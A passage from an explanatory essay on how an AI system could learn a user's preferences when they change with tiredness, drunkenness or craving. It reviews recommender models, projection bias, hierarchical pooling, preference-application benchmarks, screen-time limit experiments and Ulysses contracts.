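The key assumption is that λF is larger than λC, because people think harder when they rate something than when they pick it. If so, the gap between an item's choice score and its rating score reveals the temptation. For example, if a clip has a choice score of 6 and a rating score of 4, and λC is 0.25 and λF is 0.75, solving the two equations gives an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 7. In practice the λs are also unknown, and the algorithm estimates them together with enrichment and temptation from many users and items.

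Recommending the most enriching item doesn't work, since people may not choose it. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. The recommender therefore has to consider what the user will do if she turns a recommendation down. If she would otherwise gamble online, which is worth 1, then recommending a documentary worth 8 that she has a 20% chance of choosing yields 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 on average. A popular science show worth 5 that she has an 80% chance of choosing yields 4.2. If she would otherwise study for an exam, the best recommendation may be something dull enough that she goes back to studying.

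Anwar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with 1,000 users and 250 items. It produced more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, even when it had to estimate the values from past data. When the platform's items were better for users than the alternatives, recommending by clicks beat recommending by ratings because it kept users away from those alternatives. They then used MovieLens, a set of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens doesn't record which films people saw listed and passed over, so they simulated that data. They fitted their model on the assumption that ratings reflect only enrichment, then had simulated users choose films according to the fitted model. Their method again did best. These results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but neither test gave recommendations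 to real people.

Some evidence comes from real users. Anwar and colleagues cite a Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues, in which people were more satisfied with political tweets selected by their stated preferences than with those selected for engagement, and felt fewer negative emotions. They also cite work by Agarwal and colleagues that uses the probability that a user returns as a sign of lasting satisfaction. Return visits are harder to interpret when the product is an assistant. Helen might come back at ten in the morning because last night's answer was useful, or because it left out the penalty clause.

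None of these models includes tiredness. The natural extension would let λC fall late at night, so that temptation affects Helen's choices more. Her ratings would still need to come from a clearer state of mind than her choices, but if she rates a midnight answer at midnight, λF may have fallen too.

### How much weight tired choices deserve

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a more general method of calibrating plentiful behavioral data against a small number of deliberate answers. A platform can't survey everyone about everything, but it can survey a few people to learn how behavior relates to what people say they want. It might find, for example, that pantry owners around 50 wish they had kept to a few Doritos a week, while teenage athletes are much less bothered by how many they ate. The designer could then apply that finding to other owners of similar ages, as long as the relationship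 stays the same. A platform can also compare its own signals, since clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end or commenting on it. The clicks probably need the most correction where they differ most from these other signals.

A designer can't work out what people would want after full deliberation just by comparing signals, because even the most thoughtful thing people do on a platform isn't fully deliberate. The designer also has to assume something about whether the bias keeps shrinking as people think harder.

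Kleinberg and colleagues mention that a weighting scheme could combine the plentiful, biased signals with the scarce, better ones, without working one out. A simple version is easy to derive. Let R be the share of Helen's rested choices that favor detailed answers, and T the share of her tired choices that do. The designer wants to know her underlying rested share. R is right on average but noisy, with variance Vr. T has variance Vt and is also off by an amount b. The designer has a rough idea of the size of b but doesn't know whether tiredness pushes Helen toward detail or away from it, so he can't just subtract it. He combines the two averages:

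estimate = w · T + (1 − w) · R

If the random errors in T and R are independent, the expected squared error is

w² · (Vt + b²) + (1 − w)² · Vr

The bias contributes b² whichever way it points. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the tired average:

w = Vr / (Vr + Vt + b²)

Suppose there are 20 rested choices and 200 tired ones. A single choice between two options has a variance of at most 0.25. Using that maximum, Vr is 0.25/20 = 0.0125 and Vt is 0.25/200 = 0.00125. The table compares deleting the tired choices, pooling everything, and using the best weight. Pooling gives the tired average a weight of 200/220, or 0.91. The errors are the square roots of the expected squared error, in percentage points.

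| Size of bias (b) | Best weight (w) | Error if deleted | Error if pooled | Error at best weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.91 | 11.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 11.2 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 11.2 | 18.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 11.2 | 45.6 | 10.9 |

With a bias of 5 points, deleting Helen's midnight choices doubles the error, and even pooling is much better than deletion. With a bias of 20 points, pooling is the worst of the three, and each tired choice should get only about a thirty-third of the weight of a rested one. Pooling and deletion give the same error at a bias of about 12 points. With b at 0.2, even an unlimited supply of tired choices would raise w only from 0.23 to 0.24, whereas ten more rested choices would cut the error noticeably.

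The best weight is never zero, so if the designer knows the bias b, discounting the choices always beats deleting them. He usually won't know b exactly, but any weight up to twice the best one still beats deletion. If he assumes a bias of 0.05 when it is really 0.2, his weight exceeds that limit and his error is about 16 points. The opposite mistake gives an error of about 9 points, which is still better than deletion. So when in doubt, he should assume that the bias is large.

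The designer can't estimate b from the same 220 choices. If he estimates the bias as T minus R and subtracts it from T, he is left with R, which is the same as deleting the tired choices. The estimate has to come from other questions or other people. A small survey could provide it, and may also show the direction of the bias. Suppose the survey finds that tiredness lowers people's demand for detail by 20 points on average, with individuals typically varying by 5 points around that. The designer can correct for the 20-point drop and use 0.05 for the bias that remains, which raises the weight on Helen's midnight choices from 0.23 to 0.77. A modest amount of careful research on tired users would then be more useful than a large amount of extra logging.

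### Whether there is a true preference to recover

The formula assumes that Helen's rested preference is the right target. Infante and colleagues object to the broader idea that a person has purified preferences underneath her inconsistent choices. They say economists who rely on this idea picture an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. The economist's job is to recover the undistorted preferences. But nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

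Infante and colleagues' main example is a cafeteria customer named Joe, who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has all the relevant information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. If reasoning leaves the question open, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is in front. His choices can then depend on the display just as Joe's do, and in that case Joe has no hidden preference to recover.

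A defender might identify the inner agent with "System 2", psychologists' name for slow, deliberate thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and seems to work mostly as support for it, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself. They do accept corrections when there is an outside standard. Some customers pay more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing, and it is fair to call that a mistake. Similarly, if Helen is half asleep and about to buy the more expensive of two identical train tickets, her assistant can point it out without any theory of her inner self.

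This objection is stronger against Harsanyi's ideal than against the goal of serving rested Helen. SuperReasoner is imaginary, but Helen wakes up rested most mornings and makes choices that a learner can record. Tiredness also differs from the position of a cake because it impairs attention and self-control, which SuperReasoner has in full. Neither point explains why Helen's morning preferences should overrule her midnight ones.

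Hausman, the philosopher whose work they had criticized, replied in the same journal with *On the Econ within* (2016). He agrees that there are no inner rational agents but denies that purifying preferences requires them. He describes a person who cares about her health, sometimes binges on sugar, and deeply regrets it afterward. We can tell from her concerns and her regret that she would choose differently if she were fully rational, without imagining a second person inside her.

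Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, respond with a more detailed version of the example, about a man called Joe. Joe cares about his health, but he also cares about small pleasures, and he thinks there is a time for sticking to resolutions and a time for being spontaneous. In front of the mirror, he regrets eating the cake, but he would also have regretted reaching the cafeteria with only enough money for fruit. Asking Joe which of these moments reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on whether he is at the mirror or at the counter. Asking Helen has the same problem if she dismisses her midnight requests every morning and resents her morning instructions every night.

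Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purified preferences by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns only whether a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however she arrived at them. Infante and colleagues instead assume that a preference is rational if it comes from the right kind of reasoning. Under structural rationality, someone who intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and believes the choice is up to her should intend to choose the fruit. Her purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes fit together and otherwise changed as little as possible, a definition that involves no hidden agent.

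One difficulty is that people can often make their attitudes fit in more than one way. The cake eater could choose the fruit, but she could also give up on being healthy, and that may be just as small a change. Beck answers by treating preferences as evidence of what is good for someone rather than as what makes it good. Other evidence, such as the common knowledge that health usually improves people's lives, can then break the tie.

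Beck's version would correct less of Helen's behavior than Harsanyi's. When she asks for three sentences at midnight because she wants to go to sleep, her attitudes fit together and there is nothing to purify. With the lease, her attitudes conflict if she intends to understand it before she signs at nine and knows that three sentences can't cover it. But under this version the learner has to look for conflicts among Helen's aims at any hour, and some may be in her morning choices. Beck also points out that evidence about what is good for someone doesn't settle what to do about it, and that persuading her may be wiser than simply giving her what is good for her. Helen's assistant could keep to three sentences and use one of them to mention the penalty clause.

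## The view that each state has its own preferences

Supporters of the third view see nothing to correct when Helen asks for three sentences at midnight. They think the assistant makes a mistake if it still keeps to three sentences at eight the next morning.

Economists represent preferences like Helen's with state-dependent utility, u(c, s), which is how much a person values option c in state s. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) uses c for any experience that affects how well off someone is at the time, such as eating a meal or owning a mug, and s for whatever shapes the person's tastes at that moment, such as hunger, mood or addiction. For Helen, a long answer is worth 2.2 units more than a short one in the morning and 2.2 units less at midnight, so whether she prefers long answers depends on s.

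Thirst is a simpler case. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) uses recordings of ten water-deprived mice exploring a dark maze for seven hours. One spot supplied water at most once every 90 seconds, so its value to a mouse depended on when the mouse had last drunk there. One model learned from the data how much of this recent history mattered, and it fit the mice's behavior better than a method that needed the history added by hand.

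### Projection bias

A person can know that her tastes depend on her state and still misjudge how much. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin describe this with a formula for what they call simple projection bias:

predicted utility = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

Here s is the state she will be in, s′ is the state she is in now, and α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 0 she predicts her future tastes correctly, and at α = 1 she expects to want exactly what she wants now. In between, she knows which way her tastes will move but underestimates how far.

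Their clearest evidence comes from Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, who offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and borrelnoten (a salty snack). Each person chose a snack to receive a week later, knowing whether it would arrive right after lunch, when most people are full, or late in the afternoon, when most are hungry. Some people made this choice right after lunch and others late in the afternoon. When the researchers returned the next week, they let everyone choose again. The table shows the share who picked an unhealthy snack each time, with 50 people in each row. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures on how many people switched.

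| When choosing in advance | When the snack arrives | Unhealthy, in advance | Unhealthy, on the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

When choosing in advance, people took account of how hungry they would be, but they were also swayed by how hungry they already were.

To get a value for α, treat these shares as a rough stand-in for how much more people value the unhealthy snack. Suppose also that people whose two states matched had nothing to mispredict, so that 78% is what hungry people want and 26% is what full people want. For hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full,

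42 = (1 − α) · 26 + α · 78

which gives α = 16/52, or about 0.31. For full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry,

56 = (1 − α) · 78 + α · 26

which gives α = 22/52, or about 0.42. Converting the shares into reward differences with the logistic model gives 0.31 and 0.44, so the shortcut makes little difference here. The two values of α are not reliably different either, since Read and van Leeuwen found no sign that the effect was stronger in one direction than in the other.

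If tiredness works like hunger, Helen plans about as badly for midnight when she is rested in the morning as she does for the morning when she is tired at midnight. This complicates the case for correcting inferred preferences toward those of the rested person.

Even an α of 0.31 can lead a user to choose a rule that leaves her worse off. Suppose Helen has two thirds of her chats in the morning and the rest at midnight, and one midnight she considers telling the assistant to keep every answer short from now on. Compared with always getting long answers, she would lose 2.2 units in each morning chat and gain 2.2 in each midnight one, an average loss of about 0.7 per chat. But at midnight she expects to lose only 0.8 units in each morning chat, so she predicts an average gain of about 0.2 per chat and turns the rule on.

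She may then be slow to turn it off. Loewenstein and his coauthors describe a similar problem with durable goods such as tents, whose appeal varies from day to day. Someone with a single chance to buy is as likely to pass up a tent she should have bought as to buy one she shouldn't. Someone with many chances will probably buy on a day when she is unusually keen, and because returning things is harder than buying them, people end up with too many tents. Helen can set her rule any night, and she may never think to look for the setting in the morning.

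A learner that pools equal numbers of midnight and morning choices arrives at an estimate of zero, which is what the formula gives for Helen at α = 0.5. The learner therefore does worse than the people in Amsterdam.

### What people chose on the day

The last column of the table complicates this account. Of the 99 people who had chosen fruit in advance, 70 switched to an unhealthy snack on the day, while only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. People switched even in the groups whose hunger was the same both times. Among those who were full both times, the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to 70%. Projection bias can't explain that rise, because assuming they would be as hungry later as they were when they first chose would have been correct.

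Read and van Leeuwen attribute this reversal to the extra weight people give to immediate outcomes. Suppose fruit is worth 25 now and 200 later, a chocolate bar is worth 100 now and 100 later, and a person counts everything after the present at half its value. If she chooses on the spot, she values the fruit at 25 + 100 = 125 and the bar at 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the bar. If she chooses a week ahead, all the benefits are in the future, so she values the fruit at 112.5 and the bar at 100, and she asks for the fruit. The researchers compare this to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such people know how strong the desire is, but they demand more self-control of their future selves than of their present ones.

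So it is doubtful that the matched groups' advance choices show what people truly want. If the on-the-day choices are the better guide, the formula doesn't work, because no mixture of 70% and 92% can produce 42%. The values of 0.31 and 0.42 hold only if advance choices are the standard. By either standard, hungry people want unhealthy snacks more than full people do. On the day, 90% of the hungry people took one compared with 76% of the full ones, a gap of 14 points, while the gap between the matched groups' advance choices was 52 points. A learner should therefore record how far ahead someone was choosing as well as her state. Otherwise it may mistake the difference between planning and acting for a difference between states.

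### Estimating preferences for each state

The simplest way to build a learner on this view is to label each choice with the user's state and fit preferences separately for each state. That works for Helen's midnights and mornings, which have thirty requests each, but not for her migraines, which come one evening in twenty. After a month, the learner might have one or two migraine evenings to learn from.

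Choice researchers already have a model in which a person's preferences vary around a stable core. *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* (Krueger, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which each person's core tastes are drawn from a population-wide distribution, and her tastes on each occasion are drawn from a distribution around her core. In simulations, the paper's fitting method ran 2.8 to 17.7 times faster than two older methods, with similar or better accuracy, which matters for a service with many users.

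This model treats the variation between occasions as random, and *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2022) points out that such models can't make personalized predictions, because they don't estimate an individual's tastes in each situation. Recording the state would help. The learner could then describe Helen's preference as

population average + Helen's own difference + the state's difference

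and whatever it learned about the last term on one midnight would carry over to the next.

Partial sharing, which statisticians call partial pooling, determines how far a state may depart from the core. Gelman and Hill's textbook chapter *Multilevel linear models* gives the formula for a simple average. With n observations from one group, the estimate is

(n/σy² · group average + 1/σα² · overall average) / (n/σy² + 1/σα²)

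where σy is the typical variation within a group and σα is the typical variation between groups. (This α has nothing to do with projection bias.) The overall average counts for as much as σy²/σα² observations from the group.

Suppose Helen often asks what to cook and wants 8 ideas on average. Her requests within any one state typically vary by 4, and the averages for her different states typically vary by 2. The overall average then counts as 4²/2² = 4 observations. If she wants 3 ideas when she has a migraine, the estimate for that state starts at 8 and falls to 7.0 after one migraine evening, 5.9 after three, 4.3 after twelve and 3.4 after fifty. A separate fit would jump to 3 after the first evening, which is correct in this example but would be a poor estimate if that evening had been unusual.

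Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, tested partial pooling on radon measurements from 919 houses in 85 Minnesota counties. He removed one house at a time and predicted its level from the rest. The typical error was 0.84 when he ignored differences between counties, 0.86 when he fitted each county separately, and 0.79 with partial pooling, which shares some information between counties. Separate fits were slightly worse than ignoring the counties because some counties had very few measurements. Fitting a user's preferences separately for each state could have the same problem if some states have few observations.

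Partial sharing gives poor estimates when a state is both rare and extreme. On her third migraine evening, Helen still gets about six or seven ideas when she wants three. The learner would do better to start from what other people want when they have migraines. If other users' habits suggest a starting point of 4 ideas and the weights stay the same, Helen's estimate after three migraine evenings is 3.6. Gelman did something similar by using the uranium in each county's soil to help predict its radon. For counties left out of the data, this cut the typical error from 0.50 to 0.40.

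Preferences about whole answers have many more dimensions than a preference about how many dinner ideas to get. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) handles differences between people by giving a reward model a large set of parameters that everyone shares and a small set for each person. People only have to rank pairs of answers. A designer could try adding a small set for each state, though this would go beyond the method's original purpose.

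Alternatively, the states could differ only in how they weigh a few fixed concerns. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes such an approach for animals. Each of a few maps assigns a reward to every location, and the animal's reward at any moment is a mixture of these maps, with weights that change over time. For Helen, one map might score answers by how quickly she can finish them and another by how well they explain things, and tiredness would increase the weight on the first. The learner would then need to estimate only the weights for a new state.

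### Keeping a preference in its place

The assistant also has to apply each preference only in the state it came from, and language models have done this kind of task poorly in tests. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 756 histories of simulated users whose preferences depend on context. One is a researcher who wants classical methods in papers written with Dr. Chen and computational ones in papers written with Dr. Park. Ten models, all from early 2025 or before, were each given eight earlier conversations and had to infer what the user would want in a new one. No model got above 50% precision (the share of its inferences that were right) or 65% recall (the share of the user's actual preference that it found). The simulated users named the relevant person or tool in each request, but Helen rarely mentions that she is tired, so her assistant would usually have to infer that too.

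On the *PairPref* benchmark, newer models still apply preferences too widely. When Lu and colleagues tried an instruction that distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies, GPT-6 Astra answered both situations well in 26.8% of pairs, up from 17.9%, but it still applied the preference in both situations in 54%. Filtering memories by topic didn't solve the problem either. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. Because every answer has a length, a preference about length would pass that kind of filter at any hour.

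Leaving the preference out of the model's input had a much larger effect. Without the stored memories, GPT-6 Astra's answers scored about 11 out of 100 for reliance on the preference, compared with 78 and 67 in the two situations when it had them. So if the system can detect which state Helen is in, it would probably do better to leave out the midnight preference in the morning than to include it along with a note about when it applies.

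### Craving and drunkenness

Short answers are an easy case for this view because they do Helen little harm, but craving is much harder. The 2000 working version of the projection bias paper, by Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, includes a model of addiction in which past use makes a person worse off whether or not she uses again, and also increases her desire to use again.

Suppose that for someone who has never used the drug, using is worth 1 and abstaining is worth 0. For someone who used it yesterday, using is worth −1 and abstaining is worth −3. The second person wants the drug twice as much, by 2 units instead of 1, but is worse off even after using it than the first person is when abstaining. A learner that fits each state separately would infer only that the preference for using is stronger in the second state. Choices within a state show how the options compare in that state, but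 not whether all of them have become worse. An assistant that satisfied each state's preferences could therefore keep making people worse off while still predicting their choices accurately.

People's judgments in calm moments aren't reliable either. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, people addicted to a drug overestimate their future desire for it on days of strong craving, which discourages them from trying to quit. On days of weak craving, they underestimate that desire and may make unrealistic attempts to quit.

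If Helen comes home drunk and tells the assistant to book a nonrefundable flight for October, her request may be excellent evidence of what she wants while drunk. But it would be strange to conclude that the assistant should book the flight.

The best reply is that this misapplies the view. In the projection bias model, a person's true well-being over time is the sum of u(c, s) across days, so each consequence is valued according to the state she is in when she experiences it. Helen reads a short answer at midnight and finishes with it before she falls asleep, so her midnight preferences should decide its length. She would take the flight in October, probably sober, so her sober preferences should decide whether to book it, and the drunken request counts only for the excitement it brings her that night.

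For choices whose effects outlast the state, the working paper proposes cooling-off periods, which make buyers wait before making a decision that is hard to reverse. One of its examples is a car dealer who can get customers temporarily excited. In the model, people buy too readily and dealers put too much effort into exciting them. A waiting period reduces both problems, perhaps with little harm to worthwhile sales. Helen's assistant could hold the fare, if the airline allows it, and ask her again at breakfast.

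This reply works for the flight, but it requires more than a record of choices labeled by state. The assistant needs information about when the consequences will arrive and how large they will be. It also needs a way to weigh present pleasure against later harms, and the snack experiment shows that people weigh these differently depending on whether the snack is a week away or in front of them. A very drunk person may also not understand what she is asking for, and then her choice is weak evidence even of what she wants right now.

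Tiredness can also prolong itself, much as craving does. Suppose Helen watches short videos at midnight because she is too tired for anything else. She enjoys each one, but together they keep her up until 2 a.m., so she is more tired the next night and watches more. From her midnight choices alone, the designer would see only a growing taste for short videos. To count the lost sleep as a harm, the designer would have to find out how she feels the next day, or ask her in the morning whether the videos should stop at 1 a.m.

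## The view that the person should decide which state governs

If the assistant asks Helen in the morning whether the videos should stop at 1 a.m., it lets her decide which state's preferences to follow. Supporters of the fourth view think it should ask her whenever her preferences in different states conflict over something that matters. The record can't settle such a conflict, because it only shows what she chooses in each state, and they don't trust the designer to settle it for her.

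In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines booking a hotel room, knowing he will want to watch a film on television that night. Normally he makes sure the room has a television. But if he would rather not watch the film, he asks for a room without one, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. In either case he would watch the film if the room had a working television, so his preference at booking would show in his request but not in a log of his viewing.

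Schelling thinks most changes of mood involve no conflict. A man who has just eaten breakfast isn't hungry, but if asked what he wants for dinner, he tries to name what he will want that evening. A conflict arises only when a person in one state has strong preferences about what she does in another. By this test, Helen's short answers at midnight are an ordinary change of mood as long as she accepts them in the morning. Her late-night shopping is a conflict if she spends the morning wishing the assistant had refused. An assistant that follows this view would therefore need her direction on only a few of her habits.

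### Self-determination across contexts

*The view from Manywhere* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) develops a version of this view with an example about dessert. In it, you often have lunch at a restaurant whose desserts are very good but slightly too big, and they make you sleepy in the afternoon. Whether you order one depends on your mood, what your colleagues order, and how close to your table the chef has put the desserts.

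An economist could take whatever you order as best for you, or could try to work out what you would order if irrelevant influences had no effect. The first approach follows the principle that what someone chooses in a situation is better for her in that situation. The second follows the principle that what is better for her doesn't change with irrelevant features of the situation. Many people accept both principles, and both can hold if she always chooses the same way. But Helen picks long answers in the morning and short ones at midnight, so the first principle implies that the better length for her changes with the hour. If the hour is irrelevant, the second principle rules that out. The designer has to give up one of the principles or decide that the hour is relevant, and he can't work out which from Helen's choices.

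Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think neither a person's most careful judgment nor the choice of the moment should always win. Someone who values spontaneity would reject a rule that always imposed her careful judgment, while someone who dislikes how certain situations affect her would reject one that always followed the choice of the moment. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev instead propose a kind of contract between a person's selves. For example, your afternoon self can ask that lunch not ruin the afternoon's work, and your lunchtime self can ask that the work not ruin the meal. If you settle the matter knowing both claims, neither self has a legitimate complaint later.

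To decide which state should govern, a person needs to know what affects her choices. One criterion of self-determination compares situations by which influences on a choice are hidden from the person making it. Let M be the set of things that influence the choice and K the set of things she knows about. The hidden influences are those in M but not in K. One situation is better than another if all its hidden influences are also hidden in the other, and the other has at least one more.

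Suppose the answer length Helen asks for depends on how hard the question is, how tired she is, and a menu that preselects "short" after 11 p.m. She has never noticed the menu. Under the criterion, telling her about it is an improvement because it removes the only hidden influence, even if she keeps asking for short answers. The criterion can't rank an app that hides only the menu's effect against one that hides only the effect of her tiredness, because neither set of hidden influences contains the other. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest comparing such cases by how strongly each influence changes behavior.

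The assistant could show Helen how much her requests differ between midnight and morning. That would help her make a rule, but the assistant still wouldn't know what to do until she had made one. Knowing about an influence may also not be enough to overcome it. Helen may know that she shops because she is tired, wish that she didn't, and do it anyway.

### From asking again to binding commitments

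The mildest way to let Helen decide is to ask her again when she is in another state before storing a preference such as her midnight request for short answers from now on. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point to a similar experiment by Benjamin and colleagues, in which people faced the same retirement investment choices, described in different ways, and could then revise their answers. Those who did could say whether they had made a mistake at first or whether answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Helen's assistant could offer her the same two explanations, and only the first would be a reason to discount what she said at midnight.

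She can also give a standing instruction, such as "after midnight, do not let me buy." Schelling compares this to a friend asking you in advance to keep him from driving if he gets drunk, then later telling you to ignore the request. According to Schelling, people usually feel bound to the sober friend, who asked for the promise and to whom they will have to explain themselves the next day. But an assistant needs more detail than a friend does, so Helen has to say whether her instruction covers a taxi home and whether she can cancel it at 00:14.

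If she can cancel the instruction at once, it is little more than a reminder. If she can cancel it only after a wait, a passing urge has time to fade. If she can't cancel it until morning, she has made a binding commitment. Schelling's example of a binding commitment is a "fat farm" whose clients agree that it can keep them there until they have lost a set amount of weight. A stronger restriction protects her plan better but harms her more if the plan was wrong.

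### Evidence from screen-time limits

The best evidence on whether people want such restrictions comes from research on phone use. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in the spring of 2020. Participants installed an app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random 60% of them could also set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. A survey asked these people how much time they wanted to spend and encouraged them to set matching limits, but they were neither required nor paid to set any.

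Any change to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise one while scrolling that evening. Phone Dashboard warned people five minutes and one minute before they reached the limit, then blocked the app. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the block that they could override after a wait of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. To keep people from uninstalling Phone Dashboard, the researchers also let them opt out of limits permanently, and about 4% did.

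About 89% of the people with access set limits tight enough to affect their usual use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, people with access used the six apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than people without it. In the final week, the difference was still 19 minutes. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. About 58% would give up some money for them, and 20% would give up more than $10.

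These figures are impressive for a self-imposed restriction, but the limits would have cut 53 minutes a day from people's earlier use across all apps if they had kept to them. The effect was smaller mainly because people overrode the limits. People also spent about 12 of the 22 minutes on other apps on their phones, and they reported spending about 4 more minutes a day on the six services on other devices, although that estimate is imprecise. The net reduction may have been as little as 6 minutes a day. People with limits reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to their phones, but their overall well-being didn't clearly improve.

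Allcott and colleagues also fitted a model in which people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance, and heavy use today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. In this model, self-control problems account for 31% of the use of the six apps. This estimate depends on treating the advance plan as the standard for how much use is too much, which is the assumption in dispute. The limits are better evidence for the view that the person should decide, because participants chose for themselves whether their plans should restrict them.

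They also varied in how much restriction they wanted. Before the experiment, 34% had no interest in limits, and 42% thought they used their phones the right amount. This gives designers a reason to offer limits but little reason to impose them. Take-up may also depend on how designers offer them, since Allcott and colleagues expect that limits would have had smaller effects without the guided survey. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add in their policy brief *Digital addiction* that short videos have become far more popular since the experiment, which may have changed how addictive these apps are.

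Weaker limits, which mostly work as reminders, can fail. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi describes ten experiments on such limits by Silverman, Srna and Etkin in *Are screen time limits backfiring?* In most of them, which involved more than 3,000 adults in total, people divided five or six minutes between something enjoyable, such as browsing Pinterest, and a dull task that paid. Setting a limit on the enjoyable activity usually made no difference or increased the time people spent on it, apparently because they treated the limit as a budget to use up. In one experiment, 51% of people thought the limit had reduced their time on the activity, and only 8% correctly said it had increased that time. Very low limits did work, including when the researchers randomly assigned people to choose from a low range.

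A few minutes in an experiment isn't much like a month of evenings, and reminders don't stop anyone. Still, the contrast with Phone Dashboard suggests that if Helen wants help after midnight, a block or a delay is more likely to help than a notification. It also suggests that an assistant should check whether her rule works instead of relying on her impression.

People may keep to a goal better if they choose it themselves. ScienceAlert describes a 2026 experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues with 149 volunteers. Some chose to cut their screen time by 10%, 20% or 30%, and others were assigned a goal of 14%. Both groups earned a small reward for each day they succeeded. Over 35 days, the choosers cut their use by 49 minutes a day and those with assigned goals cut theirs by 23. A group without goals increased its use by 11 minutes. Part of the difference may come from choosers who picked the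 harder goals. In the four weeks after the rewards ended, the reductions shrank to 16 minutes for the choosers and 11 for those with assigned goals.

These experiments show that many people will restrict their later choices if someone makes it easy, and that the restrictions partly work. None of them recorded whether people were tired when they reached their limits, and none involved an assistant. They also don't establish whether earlier restrictions should override what a person chooses later when tired.

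### Anesthesia in childbirth

The hardest case for this view is a person who clearly states conflicting wishes in two different states. For example, a woman may write in her birth plan that she doesn't want anesthesia, even if she asks for it during labor, and then ask for it during labor. *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (Christensen-Szalanski, 1984) reports that women's preferences shifted toward anesthesia during labor and shifted back afterward.

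A good argument for following the woman's birth plan is that she made it calmly, with time to ask questions, and made it because she expected labor to change her mind. If a request made during labor automatically cancels the plan, writing the plan was pointless. She will probably also agree with the plan again when she looks back on the birth.

But the agreement between her earlier and later views is weaker evidence than it seems. She isn't in pain at either time, so both views may only reflect how she thinks when she isn't in pain. Schelling makes a similar point about getting out of bed. He thinks the person who sets the alarm appreciates how unpleasant it will be to get up, but he adds, "But notice: I am not in bed." And a woman who would again prefer to avoid anesthesia doesn't necessarily regret having had it.

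The argument for following what a woman says in labor is that the decision is mostly about pain she is feeling at the time. She can usually understand what she is asking for, even if she finds it hard to think. *The Ulysses contract in obstetrics* (2013) argues that staff should respect the birth plan during labor unless the woman clearly chooses something else. The plan still guides staff when she can't express a clear choice, and it protects her from decisions others would like to make for her. In McGurgan's account of Australia's Gawthorp case, the hospital service Bendigo Health was negligent in part because it failed to respect a birth plan. That supports requiring staff to respect the plan, which is different from preventing the woman from changing it.

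Schelling's strongest example on the other side is Captain Ahab in an old film of *Moby Dick*. After the whale takes off his leg, Ahab begs his crew not to burn the wound closed. He understands what will happen if they don't, but they hold him down and do it anyway. Schelling thinks nobody doubts that they were right, and Ahab shows no sign of resenting it later. So people shouldn't always follow a clear plea made in the moment. But Ahab would probably have died if the crew had obeyed him, while a woman who has anesthesia she had planned to refuse normally loses much less. If the staff are wrong to give it, she has a different birth from the one she planned, but if they are wrong to withhold it, she spends hours in severe pain while they ignore her. What she says during labor should therefore decide whether she gets anesthesia.

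The earlier statement has a better claim in the case of a Ulysses contract, a psychiatric directive in which someone who has repeated episodes of mania, for example, asks her doctors to treat her during the next one even if she refuses. It is named after Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The main justification for such a contract is that an episode can temporarily take away her ability to understand what she is refusing. She also knows from earlier episodes what she is like in that state, and can list the signs that should trigger the directive.

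People in labor usually still understand what they are agreeing to, and so do people with ordinary tiredness. Helen should therefore keep control at midnight over things that mainly affect her at midnight. If she is too drunk to understand what she is agreeing to, an instruction she gave when sober should carry more weight.

### Who chooses the governing state?

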